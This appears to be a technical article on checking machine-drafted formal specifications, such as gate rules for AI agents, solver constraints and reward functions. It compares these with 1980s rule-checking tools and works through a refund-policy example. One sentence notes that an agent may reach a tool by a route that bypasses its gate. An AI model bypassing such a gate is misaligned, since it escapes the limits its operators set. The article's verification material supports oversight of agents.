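# Verifying formal specifications drafted by language models

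## What a machine-drafted specification is and what can go wrong with it

A formal specification states what a system must, may or must not do, or what earns it a reward, in a notation exact enough for a program to evaluate. Engineers have written such specifications by hand for decades, for processor designs, railway signalling and the permissions on company databases. In the past few years, people have begun using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft them from plain English descriptions. Many of these drafts govern AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools to look up a booking, issue a refund or send a payment.

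The intent behind a specification is what the people responsible for the agent want it to mean, and an error is any place where the specification departs from that intent. The programs that apply formal specifications don't notice when a badly worded instruction makes no sense and ask about it, as a colleague might.

### Rules, constraints and rewards

Companies that let an agent handle money or records often put a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate is a program that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes, according to a set of rules. AWS's *Policy Overview*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing company, gives the example of a rule that permits the user "refund-agent" to process a refund of less than $500. When the agent asks to refund $450 on an order, the gate checks the user, the tool, the gateway the request passes through and whether the amount is less than $500.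 All four conditions hold, so the refund goes ahead. The gate would block a $600 refund, because it blocks anything that no rule permits. Rules can also forbid actions, and a matching prohibition overrides any permission.

A draft like this takes effect when an administrator attaches it to the gate and turns on enforcement. AWS also offers a logging mode, in which the gate records its decisions without enforcing them. If the company meant to allow refunds up to and including $500 but the draft allows only those under $500, the gate will block every refund of exactly $500, because it only compares the amount with the limit.

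A constraint is a condition that an answer or action must satisfy, and a solver can check it. A solver is a program that decides whether several logical conditions can all be true together, and gives an example if they can. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) describes an AWS service that turns a lender's policy document into constraints. One of them excludes a conventional mortgage when the down payment is below 20 percent. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional mortgage. Language models translate the answer into values for the solver, which calculates that the down payment is 8.57 percent and reports that the answer breaks the rule.

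The service only reports its result, and the lender's own application decides whether to rewrite the answer, withhold it or send it anyway. Other designs enforce the solver's verdict directly. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, used a language model under human guidance to translate tool-use policies into constraints. Their solver checks each tool call before it runs, and their system blocks the calls that break a constraint. In both designs, the solver's proof depends on the rules it was given. If the lender accepts smaller down payments from borrowers who buy mortgage insurance, and the draft omits that exception, the solver will prove that correct answers are wrong.

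A reward function does its work earlier, during training. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, a program tries actions, receives a number for them and adjusts itself so that high numbers become more frequent. The reward function computes the number. The system in *RF-Agent* (2026) tells a language model that it is "a reward engineer" and shows it the outline of a function that takes the position of an object and the position of a goal and returns a reward. A model might complete the outline like this:

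reward = −(distance between object and goal)

The minus sign makes a simulated robot score higher the closer it brings the object to the goal. If the draft omits the sign, training will teach the robot to carry the object away from the goal. The function affects behaviour from the first training step, and the behaviour it rewarded stays in the trained system even though the function is no longer needed once training ends. Correcting the code therefore doesn't change the system's behaviour until someone trains it again.

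Researchers have used models in this role for several years. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) lists three earlier systems. Text2Reward writes reward code from a goal in plain language, with people in the loop. Eureka adds an evolutionary search in which the model refines its own code, and REvolve draws on human feedback. *MLREF* (2026) opens with the same "reward engineer" instruction as *RF-Agent*. In *RLAR* (2026), a model writes scripts that score text, and the scores are used to train language models.

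Drafting rules for gates is a more recent practice and is already commercial. In December 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* announced a preview of a service that turns plain English into access rules for agents. According to AWS, a language model generates the rules in Cedar, the company's permission language. The service left preview on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS has since added Dogwood, a language for rules that depend on what an agent has already done. InfoQ (2026) places Dogwood's release around the end of July 2026.

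Research systems do similar work. The model in *interwhen* (2026) reads a policy and writes a small checking program for each rule. One program runs before the agent can cancel an order, and takes as input the order, its payment source and the proposed refund destination. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns the airline policy "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the tool for changing flights for basic economy bookings.

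### Intent, specification and behaviour

A person or a model first turns what a company wants from its agent into a specification, and then a gate, a solver or a training run turns the specification into behaviour. Either step can fail. The second can fail even when the specification is exactly what its author wanted. For example, a gate may have a bug, an agent may reach a tool by a route that bypasses the gate, or a training run may never produce the behaviour that the reward function favours.

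Yu and colleagues found a clear case of the other failure while developing rules for a telecom company's service agent. The written policy included the instruction "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". From this, their system produced a rule that forbids payment requests while an overdue bill is outstanding, which is the only time anyone has reason to send one. The rule named a real tool and a real condition, and a gate could run it. An enforcement layer with no judgment of its own executes such defects exactly as written, as Yu and colleagues note, so better enforcement makes the wrong outcome more certain.

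Even a mathematical proof may not catch errors made in the first step, when intent is turned into a specification. In one version of the *interwhen* method, a model writes a specification from the policy, then writes a program and a proof that the program agrees with the specification. A computer can check that proof, but the proof will still pass if the specification misstates the policy. Methods for catching errors between intent and specification therefore have to examine the specification itself, and they usually assume that the gate, solver or training program works.

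### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives the wording Barry Boehm proposed in 1984, in which an engineer asks "am I building the product right?" during verification and "am I building the right product?" during validation. In their textbook, Pezze and Young count comparing a specification with people's actual needs as validation, and comparing one description with another, or with code, as verification.

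Verifying a rule set includes checking that each rule is grammatical, that it refers to tools that exist and that the rules fit together. Validating it means checking that the rules match what the company wants. Usage varies, however. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses "validation" for a compiler's check of grammar and names, which Boehm would have called verification, and warns that this check does not confirm that a policy matches its author's intent. In one of its examples, a bank's document limits refunds to $2,500, and the rule compares the refund tool's `amount` with 2500. If the tool counts in cents, the rule is grammatical and refers to the right tool, but it limits refunds to $25.

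Sometimes the prose does not settle what the formal version should say. The same bank wants to block a transfer if the total "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000, but its document doesn't say whether failed attempts count. The machine-drafted rule counts every attempt, which AWS considers the safer reading, though it is still a guess about the intent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an ideal test, which a formal policy passes if it agrees with the prose on every decision in every situation the system can reach. The paper argues that nobody can run this test directly because ordinary language is ambiguous at every level.

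### Expert systems

The builders of expert systems met much the same problem in the 1980s. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as facts and if-then rules and applies them to a particular case. Suppose one holds the fact that Marvin is a professor, along with two rules: if someone is a professor, that person has a doctorate; if someone has a doctorate, that person is a graduate. The inference engine, the part of the program that applies rules, uses the first rule to conclude that Marvin has a doctorate, then the second to conclude that he is a graduate. When each rule uses the conclusion of the one before, the rules form a chain of inference. Working systems used such rules to recommend adhesive tapes, plan health care and diagnose equipment faults.

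A gate for an AI agent has similar parts. The details of the proposed tool call are the facts, the policy supplies the rules, and the gate acts as the inference engine. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe already separated checking that the rules are correct from checking that the program applies them correctly.

The rules of an expert system came from specialists, usually through a "knowledge engineer" who turned what they said into formal statements. Projects rarely had a complete written requirement to compare the result with. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* describes projects in which users could not say what they wanted and experts could not explain their own knowledge. Some requirements were clear, such as that a program that plans how to load a vehicle must never propose a dangerously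 unbalanced load. But a requirement that 90 percent of its plans come within 15 percent of the optimum is of little use if nobody can say what the optimum is.

Early developers tested systems such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, and XCON, which configured computers, by running test cases and judging the output. According to Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, the main open questions at the time were what standard to judge such a system against and what would make a set of test cases adequate.

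They could also read the rules. A survey of business developers found that this was the most common check, but Preece calls it arguably the least reliable, because it amounts to proofreading and the specialists who do it seldom know the formal notation. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh thought, in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (1992), that people could not reliably check large rule bases by reading them. One fault-diagnosis system for Bell Canada contained 1,060 rules or equivalent objects, which form 561,270 pairs, and a reader who compared every pair would still miss problems that arise only along a chain of rules. Programs had begun to do part of this work ten years earlier, when *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, described a rule checker for ONCOCIN, a system that advised on cancer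 treatment.

### The logic of rules

Rule checkers and solvers work on statements that are either true or false, and a few connecting words join these into larger ones. "A and B" is true when both parts are true. "Not A" is true when A is false. "A implies B", which logicians write A → B, is the logical form of an if-then rule, and it is false in only one case, when A is true and B is false. The mortgage rule looks like this:

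(down payment < 20%) → not (mortgage is conventional)

With 8.57 percent down and a conventional mortgage, the left side is true and the right side is false, so the case breaks the rule. With 25 percent down, the left side is false, and the rule holds whatever the mortgage type. The rule doesn't guarantee that 25 percent is enough for a conventional mortgage, though it is easy to misread it that way. A lender who wants that guarantee has to add another rule.

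A set of statements is satisfiable if some choice of values makes them all true. "The amount is over 300 and under 500" is satisfiable because 400 meets both conditions. "The amount is over 600 and under 500" is unsatisfiable, so a permission with that condition permits nothing. Buliani and colleagues report that the AWS gate service checks for permissions that permit nothing and prohibitions that forbid nothing before deployment. The solver's check on the chatbot's answer is also a test of satisfiability, and it fails because the mortgage rule, a down payment of 8.57 percent and a conventional mortgage cannot all hold at once.

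Logic alone supplies no facts about the world, so it allows the same person to be both an undergraduate and a graduate student. A checker will treat this combination as a contradiction only after someone has declared it impossible. Preece and colleagues call such a combination an impermissible set.

### Anomalies and errors

An anomaly is a pattern in a specification that a program can detect without knowing the intent, and that often signals an error. The main types are redundant rules, conflicts, circular chains and gaps. Consider two rules for a refund agent:

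- If the refund is under $500 and the customer has an account, allow it.
- If the refund is under $500, allow it.

The rule about account holders is redundant, because the broader rule already allows everything it allows. A program can detect this by comparing the conditions, but it cannot determine how the redundancy arose. The company may have relaxed its policy and forgotten to delete the old rule, which does no harm. Or the broader rule should have required a receipt and the draft lost that condition, in which case the agent will refund people who have no claim. Preece and colleagues use abstract symbols to make the same point, that redundancy may be a symptom of missing knowledge. Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* gives the example of two identical rules. Someone may have entered the same rule twice, or one of the copies may be wrong or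 incomplete.

Some anomalies are deliberate. For example, a designer may add a redundant rule as a shortcut so that the inference engine doesn't have to work through a long chain of rules. Preece and colleagues would still have a checker report the redundant rule, because anyone who later changes the rules in the chain may need to change the shortcut too.

Errors can also occur without any anomaly. The rule against payment requests for overdue bills and the $25 refund limit might not conflict with or duplicate any other rule. Recognising either fault requires some knowledge of the company's billing or of the units its tools use. The textbook chapter *Knowledge Representation Issues* defines an incorrect answer from a rule-based system as one that is false in the interpretation the system's author intended. On that view, debugging a medical knowledge base should involve questions about medicine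 that a doctor with no training in AI can answer.

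## Four kinds of anomaly in a rule set

Rule checkers look for four kinds of anomaly: redundancy, conflict, circularity and gaps. The makers of early checkers used these words inconsistently, so in 1992 Preece and colleagues defined all four in formal logic, and in 1994 Preece and Shinghal revised the definitions. The list is still in use. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), which concerns rules for ethical decisions, lists the same four as redundancy, inconsistency, circularity and incompleteness.

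Suppose a shop asks a language model to draft rules for an agent that handles refunds, and the draft contains these five:

- R1: If the customer bought the item within the past 30 days and their identity is verified, refund.
- R2: If the customer bought the item within the past 30 days, their identity is verified and the item is unopened, refund.
- R3: If the order has a fraud flag, deny.
- R4: If the customer's refund account is open, their identity is verified.
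- R5: If the customer's identity is verified, their refund account is open.

Each rule looks reasonable, but an agent that follows all five can never refund anyone.

### What a checker needs first

Besides the rules, a checker needs three lists from the people responsible for the rules: the inputs (facts that can come from outside), the final outcomes, and the impermissible sets. The shop's inputs are whether the purchase is recent, whether the item is unopened, and whether the order has a fraud flag. Its outcomes are "refund" and "deny", which together form an impermissible set.

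If the shop left "refund" off the list of outcomes, a checker would report that R1 and R2 lead to no listed outcome. A checker can automatically treat any statement and its negation as an impermissible set, but people who know the subject have to supply the other sets. They don't have to think of them all in advance. Preece and colleagues note that an early run of the checker often reveals combinations they should have excluded.

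An allowed input is any combination of input facts that contains no impermissible set. The shop has three yes-or-no inputs, so there are eight combinations, and all of them are allowed.

### Redundancy

A rule is redundant if removing it changes no outcome for any allowed input. Write K for the rule set, r for one of its rules, and out(K, E) for the outcomes that K gives on input E. Then r is redundant when:

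out(K, E) = out(K without r, E), for every allowed input E

A subsumed rule is the easiest anomaly to find. R2 has all of R1's conditions plus one more, and both rules lead to a refund, so R2 is redundant. Two identical rules subsume each other.

A rule can also be redundant because a chain of other rules leads to the same conclusion. DISPLAN, a program that planned health care for Britain's National Health Service, had a rule that a lucid patient has no problem with their mental state. Two other rules together gave the same result. Under the first, if a patient is lucid, the assessment of their mental state is irrelevant. Under the second, if any assessment is irrelevant, the patient has no problem in that category. According to Preece and Shinghal, the developers had added the idea of irrelevant assessments later without fully updating the older rules.

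A rule can also contain a redundant condition, as Zhang and Luqi point out in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies* (1999). Suppose one rule refunds verified customers whose item is unopened, and another refunds anyone whose item is opened. The word "unopened" is unnecessary in the first rule, because a verified customer gets a refund either way.

An unfireable rule is redundant because no allowed input makes all its conditions true. Preece and Shinghal found one in a NASA prototype that diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with gas thrusters for astronauts working outside a spacecraft. The rule was supposed to report that the automatic attitude hold, which takes its readings from a gyro, had failed to correct a roll. But the rule required the attitude hold to be off and the gyro to be on, which is impossible. Someone had written "off" instead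 of "on". COVER, the checker that Preece's group built, found the mistake only because the group had declared that combination impermissible.

Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, had already found the same slip in four of the prototype's rules. They blamed the programming language, which made developers write out dozens of nearly identical rules by hand. They also found a rule that concluded "checking thruster" instead of "checking thrusters". The rule can fire, but its conclusion has no effect because it is neither a final outcome nor a condition of any other rule. Preece and colleagues call this an unusable conclusion.

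A misspelt condition is just as easy to catch, because it matches neither an input nor the conclusion of another rule. The problem with R1 is harder to catch. Its condition "identity verified" is not an input but matches the conclusion of R4, so a check that only matches names would find nothing wrong. But R4 needs an open refund account, which only R5 can supply, and R5 needs a verified identity.

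### Circularity

Preece and Shinghal call a rule set circular when a conclusion depends on itself. More exactly, there is a rule r with conclusion H, and an allowed input E, such that:

r does not fire on E, but r fires on E together with H

R4 meets this definition. It never fires on the shop's inputs. If someone supplied "identity verified" from outside, R5 would establish that the refund account is open, and R4 would then fire and establish that the identity is verified. Since "identity verified" is not an input, nothing can establish it. R1, R2, R4 and R5 are therefore unfireable, and the shop could delete all four without changing any outcome.

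The 1992 definition by Preece and colleagues is narrower. They were concerned with inference engines that loop forever, so they required that every condition in the loop be obtainable. By that standard, R4 and R5 are unfireable but not circular. Zhang and Luqi instead call a set of rules circular if it implies a tautology, a statement that is true whatever the facts are. R4 and R5 together imply that if a customer's identity is verified, it is verified, which doesn't help in deciding about any particular customer.

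Language models also draft circular rules. Yu and colleagues describe one that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that log users in. Their checker repairs this error, but it examines one rule at a time and so misses a deadlock between two rules.

Circles can be hard to see even in a short list of rules. Three of DISPLAN's rules, slightly simplified, were:

- If a service is on the list of additional services for a problem, it supports that problem.
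- If a patient needs extra support with mobility, add an occupational therapist to the additional services for mobility.
- If the patient's carer can't help with a problem and no service supports it, the patient needs extra support with it.

To determine whether an occupational therapist supports a patient's mobility, DISPLAN has to determine whether the patient needs extra support. That depends on whether any service already supports the patient's mobility, and the occupational therapist is one of the services it has to check.

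Circular rules are not always a mistake. Preece and colleagues give the example of two rules stating that anyone with a degree is a graduate and that any graduate has a degree. These rules are useful as long as either fact can also come from outside. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) deliberately use a rule that refers to its own conclusion. Their gate, FORGE, treats a message as tainted if it comes from an untrusted source or depends on another tainted message. The reasoning can start from messages that come directly from an untrusted source, whereas R4 and R5 have no such starting point.

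### Conflict

Suppose the shop's staff explain that they verify customers with a code sent by email before the agent applies any rules. "Identity verified" should then be an input, and neither R4 nor R5 is needed. Deleting only R4 would leave R5 with an unusable conclusion. Once the shop makes this repair, R1 can fire and conflict with R3. If a verified customer bought an item last week and the order has a fraud flag, R1 grants a refund and R3 denies it.

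A rule set contains a conflict if, for some allowed input, the rules lead to every member of an impermissible set. The flagged order is such an input, called a witness. Before the repair, no witness existed because no input could make R1 fire. A single run of the checks would have found the circle and the dead rules but missed the conflict, so developers need to run them again after every repair.

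KB-Reducer, which AT&T Bell Laboratories developed in 1987, sorts rules into levels according to which other rules they depend on. It cannot assign levels to rules that depend on each other in a circle. Preece and colleagues explain that it therefore reports the circle but finds no redundancy or conflict anywhere in the rule set until someone removes the circle.

The definition covers every allowed input, not just the facts a system holds today. Zhang and Luqi call a system temporarily consistent if its rules don't clash until a certain fact arrives. The shop's rules might run for months without trouble until a recent, verified order has a fraud flag.

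Conflicts can also come from a rule that is more general than its author realised. In DISPLAN, one rule set "going home" to "no" for homeless patients. Another rule set every category of home assessment to "irrelevant" for the same patients. "Going home" was one of those categories, so the rules gave it two values, although it could hold only one.

### Gaps

A rule set has a gap if, for some allowed input E, out(K, E) is empty. With "identity verified" as an input, the shop has four yes-or-no inputs and 16 possible cases:

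| Recent purchase and verified identity? | Fraud flag? | Outcome | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Refund | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | Refund and deny | 2 |
| No | Yes | Deny | 6 |
| No | No | None | 6 |

Each row also covers both opened and unopened items, because R2 never changes the outcome. The six cases without an outcome are unflagged orders that are too old, come from an unverified customer, or both. The shop may have wanted the agent to refuse these customers, to ask the unverified ones for identification, or to do nothing.

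Two common signs of a gap are easier to find than the gap itself. One is a missing value. If an item can be small, medium or large, and the rules set a price only for small and large items, no rule applies to medium ones. The other is an unused input, a fact declared as an input that no rule refers to. Preece and Shinghal class it as a gap because the input can't lead to any outcome.

Many reported gaps are harmless. COVER reported that Bell Canada's fault-diagnosis system had no rule for a case in which no fuse had blown, the technician had replaced the fuse, and the answer to a voltage check was "no". No technician following the procedure would reach this case, because nobody replaces a fuse that hasn't blown. This was obvious to the developers, but COVER could not take it into account because the rules did not encode the order of the steps. Other gaps in the systems that Preece and Shinghal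 checked were deliberate, because the program was supposed to do nothing in those situations.

### Choosing a repair

Deleting a rule isn't always the right repair, because the same anomaly can have several causes. Preece and Shinghal count a rule with an unobtainable condition as redundant, which suggests deleting it, whereas *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* counts it as a sign that another rule is missing. The second view was more helpful for R1, because the shop needed R1 and only had to supply the missing fact. Deleting the NASA rule would have removed its anomaly too, but the program would have lost a test it needed, so the right repair was to change one word.

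R2 is redundant, so deleting it would change no outcome, but then no rule would mention whether the item is unopened, and a checker would report an unused input. The shop presumably listed that input because it was meant to matter. Perhaps the written policy allows refunds on unopened items for any reason, but on opened items only if they are faulty, and the draft of R1 is missing the words "and the item is faulty". If so, R2 would no longer be redundant once those words were restored, because it would cover unopened items that aren't faulty.

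Repairs can also interact. Suppose the shop starts with the original R1 and R2 and tries to remove the conflict by adding "and there is no fraud flag" to R1 alone. R1 no longer subsumes R2, because R2 still applies to flagged orders that R1 now excludes. One of the two conflicting cases remains, a flagged order for an unopened item. If the shop had deleted R2 first, the same change to R1 would have removed the conflict completely.

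Zhang and Luqi list several repairs for each type of anomaly. To resolve a conflict, for example, a developer can delete a rule, change its conditions or conclusion, or move it to another part of the program so that the two rules never apply in the same session. They say the choice depends on many considerations, mostly specific to the application. A checker therefore can't choose the repair, because the choice depends on the intent.

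### Rule order, exceptions and priorities

All these definitions treat rules as plain statements of fact, with no order or exceptions. They also assume reasoning is monotonic, which means extra information can add conclusions but never remove any. Many real rule systems don't work this way.

Bell Canada's system contained one rule that applied when four particular warning lamps were lit and another that applied when three of those four were lit. Formally, both rules reached the same conclusion, a fact called "DONEIT", so COVER reported the four-lamp rule as subsumed. But the advice to the technician was a side effect of each rule, and it differed. The technician was supposed to replace two groups of cards at each of two sites if all four lamps were lit, but only one group, at the second site, if just three were lit. The system gave the right advice because its inference engine used the first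 matching rule in the file, and the developers had put the four-lamp rule first.

Deleting the "redundant" rule would therefore have introduced an error. Preece and Shinghal suggested adding a condition to the three-lamp rule requiring the fourth lamp to be unlit, so that the order of the rules would no longer matter. The developers kept the original rules because the extra condition would have made them more complex. Preece and Shinghal still thought the report was worthwhile, since the order of the rules held important knowledge that a later developer could easily miss.

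Rushby and Crow found a more dangerous dependence on order in the NASA prototype. When they moved the recovery rules ahead of the test rules, the program flagged a possible fault in one side of the backpack's electronics, then declared that side sound without testing it. The original order worked only because one version of the software happened to try earlier rules first, which the manual explicitly did not guarantee. They called it "a dangerous, but widespread, delusion" that rule-based languages are declarative.

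Preece and Shinghal propose separating statements about the subject from instructions about procedure, and checking a model that contains only the statements. That would have helped with both systems, but developers seldom seem to do the extra work it takes. Preece and Shinghal had to check the working code of the five systems in their study because none of them had such a model.

The order in which rules fire can change the result even when no rule has hidden side effects. In the systems Zhang and Luqi analyse, rules add their conclusions to a working memory, and a rule that concludes "not X" deletes X from it. Suppose R3 concluded "not refund" instead of "deny". If R1 fires first, it adds "refund" and R3 then deletes it. If R3 fires first, it has nothing to delete, and the "refund" that R1 then adds stays. Zhang and Luqi still treat the rules as logical statements and would report a contradiction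 here. They call their approach approximate and admit that it may be too conservative.

A default is a rule that holds unless something prevents it, such as "refund recent purchases unless there is a fraud flag". Defaults make reasoning nonmonotonic, because if a fraud flag arrives later, the conclusion to refund must be withdrawn. *Verification and correctness issues for nonmonotonic knowledge bases* (Antoniou, 1997) classifies the anomalies that can occur in such systems and shows that existing methods can still find some of them. But inconsistency has a different meaning with defaults, namely that the rules have no extension, which is a stable set of conclusions that respects every default.

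DISPLAN's circular chain shows how this can happen. Suppose a patient's carer can't help with mobility, and no other service does. If the occupational therapist doesn't support the patient's mobility either, the patient needs extra support, so the rules assign the therapist. But once the therapist supports the patient's mobility, the patient no longer needs extra support and the reason for assigning the therapist disappears, so neither answer is stable. FORGE avoids this problem by using a language that forbids "not" within any circular chain of rules.

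Gates for AI agents usually settle conflicts and gaps by fixed priorities. If the shop wrote R1 and R2 as permissions and R3 as a prohibition in Cedar, where prohibitions override permissions and the default is to deny, Amazon's gate would allow refunds in two of the 16 cases. In FORGE a denial also wins, but whoever sets up the gate chooses what happens when no rule applies. If the shop chose "allow", the agent would give refunds in eight cases, including six in which the order is too old or the customer is unverified. Both gates always give an answer, so nobody sees a conflict or a gap while they are running. For example, the shop may have wanted a person to look at flagged orders, but either gate will refuse the refunds.

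Checkers for these languages therefore need different definitions. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that reports permissions that another permission makes unnecessary, permissions with impossible conditions, permissions that a prohibition cancels completely, and rule sets that deny every request of a certain kind. It would report R2 as unnecessary, but it would not report the clash between R1 and R3, because R3 cancels only half of the cases that R1 permits. Developers write prohibitions to make exceptions, so a tool that reported every overlap would mostly report rules that work as intended.

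However, some partial overlaps are errors. In an AWS example, a photo-sharing service lets people view their own photos and any public ones. A developer splits this rule into two permissions and adds a prohibition on viewing private photos. Owners can then no longer see their own private photos, although the new version looks equivalent to the old one. Each permission still allows some requests, so none of the four anomaly checks would report a problem. The tool found the error only by comparing the new rules with the old ones.

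## How programs find anomalies, from rule tables to solvers

The definition of each anomaly covers every allowed input, and even a modest rule set has too many inputs to try one by one. The first checkers mostly compared rules in pairs instead. Later ones traced each conclusion back to the inputs that lead to it, and current ones translate the rules into logic and use a solver to look for anomalies.

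### Comparing rules in pairs

The Rule Checker Program, which Suwa and colleagues built for ONCOCIN in 1982, arranges rules in tables. It makes one table for each quantity that the rules can set, and keeps rules apart if the inference engine uses them at different stages. Take the shop's repaired rules, in which "identity verified" is an input and R4 and R5 are gone. Their table would look like this:

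| Rule | Recent purchase? | Verified? | Unopened? | Fraud flag? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Yes | Yes | – | – | Refund |
| R2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Refund |
| R3 | – | – | – | Yes | Deny |

A dash means the rule ignores that fact. The program compares the rows two at a time and finds that R1 subsumes R2. For n rules, it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 3 for 3 rules and 4,950 for 100.

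Finding gaps takes much longer, because the program goes through every combination of values and looks for one that no row covers. If one parameter has m possible values and a second also has m, there are m × m combinations, and each further parameter multiplies the total by m again. For p parameters:

number of cases = m × m × ... × m (p times) = m^p

The shop has four yes-or-no parameters, so it has 2^4 = 16 cases. Preece and colleagues mention a rule base with 16 parameters of six values each, which has 6^16 cases, or about 2.8 trillion. The method worked for ONCOCIN because its rules were already divided into small groups. In two of the Preece group's rule bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, more than 90 percent of the rules set the same parameter, so they would have ended up in one huge table.

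CHECK, a program from the aerospace company Lockheed, uses three tables, each with a row and a column for every rule. The "if-if" table records how the conditions of two rules compare, for example whether they are the same or one set contains the other. The "then-then" table does the same for conclusions. For R2 and R1, the if-if entry is "superset" and the then-then entry is "same", so R1 subsumes R2. In *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1985) thought that CHECK's algorithms would suit most rule-based systems.

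The "then-if" table marks each case in which one rule's conclusion is a condition of another. CHECK follows these marks from rule to rule and reports any path that returns to its starting point. It would find the circle in the shop's original draft, where R4 and R5 each supplied the other's condition. The Rule Checker Program doesn't check for circles. A later paper on CHECK, *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, adds unnecessary conditions to the list of anomalies.

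Neither program would find the conflict between R1 and R3. According to Preece and colleagues, the Rule Checker Program reports a conflict only if one rule's conditions include all of the other's, and CHECK only if the two sets of conditions are identical. R1 tests the date and the customer's identity, while R3 tests only the fraud flag, so the rules share no conditions, even though a single order can satisfy both.

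### Tracing conclusions back to the inputs

Comparing pairs also misses redundancy that runs through a chain of rules. Suppose the shop adds two rules about reviews, so that three rules now deal with fraud flags:

- R3: If the order has a fraud flag, deny.
- R6: If the order has a fraud flag, it is under review.
- R7: If the order is under review, deny.

The shop could delete R3 without changing any outcome, because R6 and R7 together deny every flagged order. Comparing the rules two at a time doesn't reveal this redundancy, because R3 and R6 share only a condition, R3 and R7 share only a conclusion, and R6 and R7 share neither.

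KB-Reducer finds cases like this. Ginsberg (1988), in *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, showed that its method can in principle detect every contradiction and redundancy in a rule base that uses only simple true-or-false statements. For each conclusion, the program computes a label, which is a list of the smallest sets of inputs that lead to it. On the three rules above, it would work like this:

1. It sorts the rules into levels. R3 and R6 depend only on an input, so they are at level 0. R7 depends on R6, so it is at level 1.
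2. It processes level 0. R3 gives "deny" the label {fraud flag}, and R6 gives "under review" the same label.
3. It processes level 1. R7's condition is "under review", which the program replaces with its label, {fraud flag}. R7 therefore leads to "deny" from {fraud flag}, a set that is already in the label for "deny".
4. It looks for rules that are the only source of some set in some label. R6 is the only source for "under review", so the program treats it as necessary. R3 and R7 both supply the same set for "deny", so the program reports both as redundant.

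The shop can delete R3 or R7, but not both. Deleting R7 would leave R6 with an unusable conclusion, so R3 is the better choice. In the original version of step 4, the result depended on the order in which the program computed the labels. The developers published a corrected procedure in 1989.

KB-Reducer also uses labels to find the conflict that the earlier programs miss. The label for "refund" is {recent, verified}. R2 would add {recent, verified, unopened}, but KB-Reducer discards any set that contains another set in the label. It then combines a set from the "refund" label with one from the "deny" label to get {recent, verified, fraud flag}. This contains no impermissible set, so an order could have all three features, and KB-Reducer reports a potential contradiction.

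Lockheed's next checker, EVA (Expert Systems Validation Associate), uses a theorem prover, a program that tries to derive one statement from others. *Building validation tools for knowledge-based systems* describes EVA as a set of separate checks that can work on rules from any expert-system package once EVA has translated them into its own notation. To test whether a rule is redundant, EVA removes it, assumes its conditions are true and tries to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. If it removes R3 and assumes a fraud flag, R6 and R7 still lead to "deny", so R3 is redundant. If it removes R7 and assumes an order is under review, the remaining rules don't lead to "deny", so EVA would report only R3. KB-Reducer reports both R3 and R7 and leaves the choice to the developer.

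To find conflicts, EVA starts from an impermissible set, such as "refund" and "deny", and tries to prove every member of it, assuming whatever inputs it needs. If it succeeds, the inputs it assumed are the witness. Preece and colleagues could not tell whether the approach was practical for large systems, because the papers on EVA reported no results from real systems.

### The cost of following chains

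A program that traces a conclusion back to the inputs has to account for each condition of the rule that produced it. If that rule has b conditions and each one comes from another rule with b conditions, there are b × b paths after two steps. Preece and Shinghal therefore estimate the number of paths as b^d, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, a chain of two rules gives 9 paths and a chain of ten gives 59,049.

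KB-Reducer's worst case is just as bad. A set in a label can require an input to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n inputs allow up to 3^n sets. Ginsberg thought this would rarely matter, because people would have to write rules that distinguished all those combinations. In practice, the program took ten hours and generated 35,000 sets to check a base of 570 rules.

Boeing's results were less encouraging. Williamson and Dahl (1993), in *Knowledge Base Reduction for Verifying Rule Bases Containing Equations*, extended the method to rules that calculate and compare numbers. Their program checked one base of 123 rules in just over five minutes, but took about 120 hours on another with 156. On most of the rule bases they tried, it got stuck while computing labels. They found that the number of rules was a poor predictor of running time because it didn't reflect how the rules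 were connected. They let users interrupt the program and check only the rules it had already processed, which was about two-thirds of them in the cases where it had got stuck.

Preece's group divided the work of their own checker, COVER, into three tiers, so that developers wouldn't have to pay for the most expensive checks every time:

| Tier | What COVER examines | What it finds | Cost grows with |
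|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity check | Each rule against lists of inputs, outcomes and conclusions | Conditions nothing can supply, unusable conclusions, unused inputs, circles | n |
| Rule check | Each pair of rules | Subsumed rules, conflicting pairs | n² |
| Extension check | Every chain of rules | Other redundancy, other conflicts, gaps | b^d |

A developer could run the integrity check after adding a few rules and save the extension check for major changes. Starting with the checks that need less computation also makes the results easier to understand. If two conflicting rules share a condition that several chains can supply, the extension check reports a conflict for every combination of those chains, although the developer only has to repair one pair of rules.

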